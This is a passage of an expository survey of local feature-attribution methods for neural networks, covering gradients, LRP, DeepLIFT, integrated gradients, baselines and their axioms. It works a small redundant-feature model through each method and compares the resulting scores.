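# Scoring how much each input feature and each neuron matters to a single prediction

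## What a local importance score measures

A local importance score measures how much one component of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output on that input. The component is usually a pixel or patch of pixels for an image classifier, a word or part of a word for a language model, and a column in a table for a model that predicts loan defaults. Researchers also compute such scores for parts of the model itself, such as a single neuron. Other names for these scores include attributions, saliency, relevance and, for text, highlights.

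A neural network can use millions of multiplications to make one prediction, as the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out, and nobody can follow them all by hand. A score for each pixel or word summarizes that computation in a form people can read. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from automated fact-checking. A language model judges a claim against some evidence, and the highest-scoring input words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A user can learn something from that list about what the verdict was based on, but only if the scores measure what the user thinks they measure. Often they do not, because methods said to measure "importance" measure at least three different quantities.

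### One model, one output, one input

We treat the model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), whose d components are the features, and returns a single number f(x). Real models return many numbers. An image classifier may return a score for each of 1,000 classes, and a language model returns one for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. We therefore have to choose one output as f(x) before computing importance scores, typically the logit (raw score) of one class or the log-probability of one token.

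An input's importance score depends on which output is being explained. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three coupled equations that meteorologists use as their standard example of chaos. When they added up importance over all three outputs, the second variable ranked first. When they scored each output separately, they found that most of that variable's importance came from its effect on the forecast of the third variable, which the sum did not show.

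The model computes many intermediate values between input and output, and these can have scores too. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines one score for the influence of input feature i on f(x) and another for the influence of component k on the same f(x), where a component may be a neuron, a layer or an attention head (the part of a language model that carries information from one word to another). We can call all of these "internal units", along with pieces of the weight matrices and "learned features", which are patterns that researchers extract from a model's activations with a second network, a sparse autoencoder.

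*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores an internal unit by ablation, which means replacing the unit's value and rerunning the model. The experiment set one learned feature in a language model to zero and measured the change in the logit of the token that the feature most promotes. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1. Zeroing a comparable feature from the same layer, on the same prompt, changed that logit by only 0.02 to 0.12.

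### Three quantities under one name

The output's sensitivity to feature i is the change in the output divided by a tiny change in that feature, which is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. Its size shows how steeply the output responds at this particular input, and its sign shows whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

A contribution score is the share of the output, positive or negative, that a method assigns to one feature. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) distinguishes contribution from sensitivity by their units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. For a model that forecasts temperature from air pressure, these are degrees per hectopascal and degrees. The paper gives the example f = sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 0. A small change in x₁ changes the output by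 about the same amount, because the sine has slope 1 at zero, while a small change in x₂ has almost no effect, because the cosine has slope 0 there. Yet the output is 1, and all of it comes from the cosine. So x₁ ranks first by sensitivity and x₂ ranks first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

Papers use the word "saliency" for different quantities. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which is about text models, uses it only for contribution, which it distinguishes from sensitivity. Higgs and colleagues, like much of the work on images, use it for the plain derivative.

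Most contribution methods divide up a difference, namely the output on the input x minus the output on some reference input x′. Writing φᵢ for the score of feature i, they aim for

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

Importance scores satisfy completeness if they sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls this property "summation-to-delta". With d features, completeness gives one equation in d unknown scores, so it does not determine how to divide the total among the features, and different methods use different rules to do so. The Shapley value, for example, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

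The remaining quantity starts out as a set, the small group of features that a preserving mask picks out because they suffice to keep the model's output when something else replaces the rest. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls the smallest such group a minimal sufficient reason. Keeping every feature always preserves the output, so what matters is how small the group can be. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes a subset-minimal group, which stops being sufficient if any of its features are removed, from a sufficient group with the fewest possible features. Suppose feature A alone preserves a prediction, and so do B and C together. Then {B, C} is subset-minimal, because neither B nor C is sufficient alone, but {A} is smaller. One prediction can have several sufficient groups, and a mask shows one of them. A deletion mask instead picks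 out a small group whose removal destroys the output.

A hard mask keeps or removes each feature entirely, while a soft mask gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. A soft mask m replaces each input feature xᵢ with mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x′ᵢ, where x′ᵢ is the feature's value in a reference input. The weights mᵢ can serve as importance scores.

*Methods Overview* similarly sorts local methods into sums of feature effects, responses to changes in a feature, and explanations that rest on a subset of features. Higgs and colleagues could test part of how much this distinction matters in practice because they had the exact equations of the system that their network imitates. From the equations alone, they computed a sensitivity and two kinds of contribution. They compared these with the scores of seven explanation methods applied to the network, which forecasts the system almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999).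 The ten sets of scores fell into three groups: plain derivatives, methods that in effect multiply derivatives by the input, and methods that measure from a chosen reference state. Each of the three sets computed from the equations fell into the group that shares its mathematical form. Correlations between the signed scores of the first two groups ranged from −0.08 to 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35.

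The scores computed directly from the physics disagreed in the same way as the scores from the network, so it is hard to attribute the disagreement to faults in the network or bugs in the methods. However, the study used only three variables, far fewer than a photograph has, and did not include masks.

### What stands in for absence

Contributions and masks both compare the input with a version of it in which something is missing. A neural network normally cannot run with a missing value, because it has a fixed number of input slots and each must hold a number. The number that replaces the missing value is called the baseline. Cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value comes from, needs no baseline because a player can be left out of a coalition.

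Zero is the usual baseline, but it can be a bad one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts patient risk from features including blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would mean that the patient is dying, not that the value is unknown. Contribution methods like those the article studies also multiply by the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a patient whose blood sugar really was zero would get a score of zero for it, even though it is what makes the prediction alarming. Similarly, when the baseline for an image is all black, black pixels always score zero, even if they make up the killer whale that the classifier has recognised.

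Changing the baseline can reorder the features even when the model and input stay fixed, and both orderings can be correct because they describe different comparisons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1, but changing either feature alone leaves it at 0, so a symmetric rule gives each feature ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), the output also rises from 0 to 1, but only x₂ changes, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0.

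Shrikumar and colleagues' rule of thumb for choosing a baseline is to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits on a black background, they use black. For DNA sequences, they use the average frequencies of the four letters, or shuffle the sequence many times and average the results. A neuron's baseline is the value it takes when the network runs on the baseline input, so its "absent" value need not be zero.

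Sometimes the question determines the baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with US bank stress tests and loan-loss forecasts, where an analyst has to explain why this run's figure differs from the last run's. The obvious baseline is the earlier run's inputs. If the analyst instead averages over a broader range of plausible earlier runs, the scores add up to the gap between this run and an expected forecast, rather than the gap between the two actual runs.

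Other scores have a baseline that nobody chose. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's own value amounts to measuring from zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. The Lorenz system never visits zero in its original coordinates. Engineers routinely rescale inputs to have mean zero before training, and the same formula then measures from the average state. Plain derivatives avoid the issue, but only because they describe just the immediate surroundings of one input.

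Masks have a similar problem. A definition of a sufficient group must specify what happens to the features outside the group, and published definitions differ, so a group can be sufficient under one definition but not another. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* requires the prediction to hold for every value those features could take within a fixed distance of the input. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) draws their values at random from a distribution conditioned on the kept features, and requires only that the prediction hold with at least a set probability.

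The filled-in input may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a photograph has a grey hole in it, for example, the hole itself may cause the output to drop. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) say that an image baseline, meaning the values that replace removed pixels, should remove the information and keep the picture close to normal ones. None of the existing baselines they tested did both. Most did not even remove the information reliably, since the classifier still confidently named a class when shown an image made only of baseline values. They also ranked more than 15 scoring methods by how fast a classifier's output fell as they removed the top-scoring pixels, and the ranking changed with the baseline. They proposed a baseline tailored to the model, which improves the trade-off between the two requirements.

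Sarpong and Commey argue that scores should depend on the baseline, and that this dependence is a fault only when an author hides the choice of baseline or presents the scores as the only possible ones. That seems right for the bank analyst, who has a comparison in mind, but it helps less with a photograph of a dog, because few people could say which picture without a dog they meant to compare it with.

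### Local or global, faithful or plausible

A local score concerns one input. A global explanation describes what a model relies on across a whole distribution of inputs, and it can't be inferred from a single local score. For example, blood sugar may score near zero for a patient whose level is ordinary, yet be the feature the model relies on most across all the hospital's patients. Averaging local scores over many inputs is a common way to build a global explanation, but it is valid only under certain conditions.

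Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

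An experiment in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how judging an importance map by eye can go wrong. A network classified images of handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, and the brightness of each image's top left corner encoded the correct answer. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, outlined the digit, while a contribution method highlighted the corner. Most people would prefer the outline, but removing the corner patch showed that the network relied heavily on it, so the map that highlighted the corner was the faithful one. For the same reason, Sarpong and Commey object to tests that grade a map by its overlap with a box a person drew around the object.

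Usefulness is also a poor proxy for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore treats utility as a quality separate from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will be inaccurate for some inputs, so it makes sense to measure how inaccurate it is and how often.

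### A model with a redundant pair

A model small enough to check by hand shows where the methods part company:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃.

For example, a classifier might score how negative a film review is. The features x₁ and x₂ mark the words "dreadful" and "awful", either of which is enough to make the review negative, and x₃ marks a milder complaint that counts separately. The model needs one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is f = 1 − h + 0.5·x₃. The neuron and its two inputs follow an illustration in Shrikumar and colleagues.

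For the input (1, 1, 1), 1 − x₁ − x₂ equals −1, so h is 0 and f is 1.5. For the baseline (0, 0, 0), h is 1 and f is 0. Complete contribution scores must therefore sum to 1.5. Setting features to their baseline values in every combination gives the following outputs.

| Features removed | Input to the model | h | f | Drop from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x₁ | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
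| x₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x₃ | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| all three | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The feature x₃ is easy to score because removing it lowers the output by 0.5 regardless of which other features are removed. Removing x₁ alone doesn't change the output, because x₂ keeps the sum at 1 and the neuron stays off. The same is true of removing x₂ alone. Removing both turns the neuron on and lowers the output by 1.

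No single score for each feature can agree with every row. The second row requires 0 for x₁, the third requires 0 for x₂, and the fifth requires the two scores to add up to 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) generalizes this requirement into a test that the scores of any n features sum to the change in output when those n are removed. It proves that the methods it compares pass for every n only if the model behaves linearly. This model does not, because x₁ and x₂ are redundant, and the methods differ in how they handle the 1 that the two features account for jointly.

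## 2009 to 2017: Scores from gradients and backward passes

The toy model's table took eight runs for three features, and the same table for d features would take 2ᵈ runs. Derivatives take much less computation because backpropagation, the algorithm engineers use to train networks, computes the derivative of one output with respect to every input feature in a single backward pass. That pass takes only a few times as much computation as one run of the model. Several of the best-known scores of this period build on such a pass.

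### The gradient of one prediction

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues sought to explain single predictions from any classifier. Most tools at the time ranked features for a whole dataset. For a two-class classifier, let p(x) be the probability it gives to the positive class. They explain the prediction at x₀ with the gradient of p at x₀, whose entries ∂p/∂xᵢ give the sensitivity of that probability to each feature.

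In one of their examples, a classifier separates *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species using four measurements of each flower. Petal length and width mattered most for both other species, but in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference. The classifier takes a vote among the most similar training flowers, so it has no smooth probability to differentiate. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a second, smooth classifier to imitate its labels and differentiated that one. The resulting scores describe the second classifier, so their accuracy for the original depends on how closely the second one matches it.

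Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values, kept the largest absolute value for each pixel, and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. To locate an object, they used a segmentation algorithm that learned the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency and the background's from the 30% with the lowest, then drew a box around the resulting shape. This method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on boxes. That is good for a network trained only on class labels, but it is more evidence that the maps are plausible than that they are faithful, because a network may also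 rely on the background.

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated the probability. Differentiating the probability makes every feature's score shrink as the model becomes more confident. If p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a raw score s, then ∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p)·∂s/∂xᵢ, and the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001 at p = 0.999. With many classes, a class's probability can also rise just because the scores of the other classes fall, a problem Simonyan and colleagues raised about a related technique.

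They also showed that an existing visualisation method, the deconvolutional network, does almost the same calculation. The two differ only at ReLU neurons, where the gradient passes back through neurons that were on during the forward pass, while a deconvolutional network passes back only the positive part of the backward signal.

### Two faults and a partial repair

Simonyan and colleagues motivated their maps with a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, in which the size of a weight is a natural measure of importance. But the gradient of a linear model is w for every input. If a loan model were linear in income and debt, every applicant would get the same two scores, even one with no debt. The scores would describe the model correctly, but not how much income and debt contributed to a particular applicant's result.

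The repair is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For the linear model this gives wᵢxᵢ, the term that feature i adds to the sum. The applicant without debt now gets 0 for debt, and the scores add up to f(x) − b, which is f(x) − f(0). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners already looked at these products when debugging linear models. For a nonlinear model, gradient × input extends the slope at x in a straight line back to zero, so its scores add up to f(x) − f(0) only if that line reaches f(0) there.

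Gradient × input often fails to account for the full change in output from the baseline, because the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, although x alone moved the output from 0 to 1. The same happens with the redundant pair in the toy model. At (1, 1, 1) the hidden neuron is off, and small changes in x₁ or x₂ leave it off. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0.5), and so is gradient × input, since every feature equals 1. These scores add up to 0.5, but the output rose by 1.5 from the baseline. "Dreadful" and "awful" both score zero, although they are the main reason the model rates the review as negative.

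### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) presented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the output f(x) as the total "relevance" and redistributes it backward through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until all of it is assigned to the pixels.

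Conservation alone does not determine how much of the output to assign to each feature. For a linear classifier, one could divide f(x) in proportion to the absolute size of each term, but then every feature would get the same sign as the output, even features that counted against it. One could instead give each feature its own term plus an equal part of the constant b. Both rules conserve the total, but only the second gives sensible signs. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

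Their basic rule follows the forward pass. Neuron i in the lower layer has activation aᵢ and sends zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j above it. Neuron j adds up what it receives, plus its constant, the bias bⱼ, to get zⱼ. If j has relevance Rⱼ, it sends back

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ,

and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above. A neuron that supplied 30% of the sum gets 30% of the relevance. An input that pushed against the sum gets relevance of the opposite sign.

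The ratio becomes huge when zⱼ is close to zero. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which absorbs a little relevance, or all of it if ε is very large. The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative inputs, with weights α and β that sum to 1, so the user can choose how heavily to count evidence against the class.

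The inputs of neuron j together receive only Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and the bias absorbs the rest. In the toy model, the output neuron computes 1 − h + 0.5·x₃, where the 1 is a bias. At (1, 1, 1), h = 0, so the relevance of 1.5 splits into 1 for the bias, 0 for the hidden neuron and 0.5 for x₃. The hidden neuron therefore passes no relevance to its inputs, and the scores are (0, 0, 0.5), the same as for gradient × input.

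This follows from the rule. The relevance of the output neuron equals its activation times the derivative of f with respect to that activation. If the same holds for a ReLU neuron j that is on, its activation is zⱼ, so zⱼ cancels in the rule, and the relevance of each neuron below is also its activation times its derivative. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, and the same argument works with biases as long as they keep their share of the relevance.

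Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's relevance over the neuron's inputs if necessary. Spreading it evenly in the toy model gives (0.25, 0.25, 1). The total is now correct, but x₃ scores four times as much as x₁, although removing x₃ lowers the output by only 0.5, whichever other features are present. So the basic LRP rule leaves out the redundant pair's joint effect, and spreading the bias's relevance evenly assigns half of that effect to x₃, which did not contribute to it.

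### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline, then explains the difference between the two outputs. It gives each nonlinear neuron a multiplier that relates the change in the neuron's input to the change in its output. Under the "rescale" rule, as stated in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), the multiplier is the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its summed input. One backward pass combines the multipliers in the same way as derivatives, and a feature's contribution is its change from the baseline times its total multiplier.

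In the toy model, the hidden neuron's summed input is 1 on the baseline and −1 on the input, a change of −2. Its output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is therefore ½, whereas the gradient at the input was 0. The feature x₁ changes the summed input by −1. This contributes −½ to the neuron's output and, because f subtracts h, +½ to f. The same holds for x₂. The scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which add up to 1.5.

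Using the whole step from baseline to input also removes sudden jumps in the scores. For a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input is 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.01. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives 0.01 at x = 10.01. Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately, so that two large effects that cancel inside a neuron don't both disappear from the scores. A later extension, DeepSHAP, approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT scores over many baselines.

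### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues published their own repair in the same year. They had looked for an experiment that could rank the existing methods and found none that could separate a badly behaved model from a badly behaved explanation, or either from the effects of feeding the model strange images. So they started from properties that any contribution score should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
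- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- Symmetry: two features that the model treats interchangeably get equal scores if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

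The plain gradient fails sensitivity wherever the output is flat. So do deconvolutional networks and a relative, guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. Their example uses two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The functions f and g have the same output everywhere. At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. The scores differ because DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of finite changes, one layer at a time. The chain rule guarantees that intermediate steps don't affect derivatives, but it does not hold for these ratios.

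Sundararajan and colleagues report the same fault for LRP, but whether LRP has it depends on the rule. If biases keep their relevance, the basic rule gives (3, −1) for both networks. These scores are invariant here but incomplete, since they sum to 2 and the output is 1. Spreading the bias evenly gives (2.5, −1.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, which is complete but no longer invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues also say that LRP avoids the sensitivity fault, but the basic rule does not avoid it in the toy model.

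Integrated gradients keeps true derivatives but takes them along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The integral is the average derivative along that line. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The rate at which f changes along the line is the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ over all features, and integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′).

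In the toy model, the line runs through the points (α, α, α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 until α reaches ½, because x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same as DeepLIFT's. With the same baseline, the two methods always agree when a network has only one layer of nonlinear neurons, because each neuron's summed input then changes at a constant rate along the line. With more layers, they can give different scores, as they do for g, where integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5).

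| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum (f rose by 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, bias keeps its relevance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, bias relevance spread evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over m equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a way to check the approximation, because the scores should add up to a known number. With m = 20, the toy model's scores are (0.45, 0.45, 0.5), which add up to 1.4. This is 7% too low, so the average needs more points. With m = 300, the sum is 1.493.

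The scores were useful for finding bugs. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours. This happened because the architecture had a flaw: it treated atoms alike if they were the same element and had the same number of each type of bond. In a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the scores showed that the name "charles" was a trigger for "yes or no".

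The formula can still produce noisy scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that in networks with ReLU neurons there may be no limit on how fast the scores change as the input changes.

### Is integrated gradients the only choice?

Much of the method's appeal came from a claim that it is the only one with these properties. The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input, and integrating derivatives along any of them gives a complete set of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method's uniqueness with two claims that are false as stated. The first, for which they cited a theorem from economics, is that only such path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry.

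Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, refuted the claim about symmetry. For f = x₁·x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it, so the scores are equal only if the path divides the square into equal areas. For the scores to be equal for every symmetric function, the two features must have equal values along the whole path. But symmetry requires this only when the features start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in all others. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to stop using straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gave a more practical counterexample, a path that adapts to the model to avoid regions with steep gradients, and included a proof that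 it preserves symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness, which had assumed only that the model is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Some such functions rise from 0 to 1 even though their derivative is zero almost everywhere. Completeness holds for ordinary networks if the derivatives exist at almost every point of the path. For max(x₁, x₂), they don't exist anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, so the method's scores are undefined for a path along that line.

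Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn refuted the claim about path methods. The theorem from economics is about dividing a project's cost among participants, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks have no such restrictions, so paths that double back are also allowed. For the earlier example f = x₁·x₂, one such path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). It gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. These add up to 1, as required, and the method satisfies the other three properties, but x₁ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

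They ruled this out with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

That class still includes the Shapley value, which averages over the paths that switch features on one at a time, so another condition is needed to single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that several would work. Among methods that use a single path on which no feature reverses direction, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies symmetry and gives the same scores when a feature changes units, say from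 Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among all methods with a baseline, it is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and "symmetric monotonicity". Roughly, this last axiom requires that if one feature's derivative is never larger than another's, its score per unit of change is not larger either.

The extra axioms are open to dispute. For f = x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with both features going from 0 to 2, integrated gradients divides the output 100 to 1, and the Shapley value divides it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the first division fairer. But for f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives everything to x₁, and the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. Their theorems are better read as describing what someone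 accepts by choosing integrated gradients than as a reason why everyone must choose it.

### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Two other methods from 2017 became popular because their maps look cleaner. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. The same averaging works for integrated gradients. Averaging helps against jitter but only a little against saturation. In the toy model, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature brings x₁ + x₂ below 1 in about 8% of the samples, so x₁ and x₂ each score 0.08 instead of 0.

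Grad-CAM scores regions of an image using a convolutional layer, whose channels each map where some pattern occurs. It computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each channel and averages it over positions. It then sums the channel maps, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero. Users normally choose the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Grad-CAM cannot show which pixels within a region mattered, because its map is only as fine as that layer.

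### Backward rules for transformers

LRP's basic rule fails to preserve total relevance in two parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum with fixed weights, but an attention head computes its weights from the input, so its output consists of products p·v in which both factors vary. Gradient × input assigns the value pv to each factor, so the total is twice as large as it should be. Normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size, lose relevance instead. Doubling the vector leaves the layer's output practically unchanged, so the scores of the vector's entries add up to almost zero.

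Researchers added rules for these operations one by one. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to score attention heads, but did not carry relevance back to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions that did reach the input applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks. It uses an identity rule for activation functions, which passes each neuron's relevance back unchanged. AttnLRP (2024) splits a product's relevance equally between its factors. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes the efficient form of AttnLRP as gradient × input with altered derivatives at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation steps. This form still needs only one backward pass.

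Later work has extended LRP's coverage. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for the positions of tokens as well as the tokens themselves. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records to compute derivatives, and aims to cover any architecture without new code for each type of layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the change in output when one component is left out. Even perfect agreement would not prove the scores right, because in the toy model leaving out one word and basic LRP both give zero for each of the redundant words.

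### Completeness within regions

*Soft Local Completeness* (Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) objects that completeness is too easy to satisfy, since an arbitrary map can be rescaled until its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Even a map that gives every pixel the same score can pass. The paper proposes a stricter requirement, that the scores within a region should add up to the model's response when given only that region.

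Their method, SLOC, draws many random masks over patches of the image, replaces the hidden patches with black, and records the response, which is the class probability minus its value for an all-black image. The "completeness gap" for each mask is the difference between this response and the sum of the scores in the visible patches. Gradient descent then adjusts an initial map of scores to reduce the squared gaps, each divided by the number of visible pixels, plus penalties that favour smooth and sparse maps. The method doesn't need derivatives of the model. In an example with an owl, the response stays at 0.8 whichever of several outer regions a mask hides, so the scores must concentrate in the central strip that all the masks leave visible.

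Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared scoring methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a DenseNet classifier. Starting with the highest-scoring pixels, they either added pixels to a blank image or removed them from the photograph, and measured the average class probability, which should be high when adding and low when removing. SLOC scored 60.5 for adding and 9.1 for removing, against 44.1 and 11.2 for integrated gradients. Both tests hide parts of images, which gives SLOC an advantage because it fits its scores to the model's responses to partly hidden images. A benchmark of bird images is more independent because its models' training includes images with parts removed. SLOC still led on that benchmark with a ResNet classifier, scoring 0.78 against 0.63 for integrated gradients, but with a vision transformer it led the next-best method by only 0.88 to 0.87.

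The requirement has to be soft because no set of scores can meet it for every region. In the toy model, x₁ alone, x₂ alone, or both together bring the output to 1. Minimising the squared gaps over all seven non-empty masks, without the penalties, gives scores of about (0.72, 0.72, 0.56). The masks that show only one of the two redundant words pull that word's score towards 1, which raises the sum of the scores to 2, although the output rose by only 1.5.

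## 2010 to 2017: Scores from removing sets of features

SLOC's approach of hiding parts of the input and rerunning the model comes from an older family of methods. These methods don't need derivatives, so they also work for decision trees and for models that a user can access only through an interface. However, each explanation requires running the model many times.

### Removing one feature at a time

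The simplest score of this kind is the drop in output when one feature goes missing:

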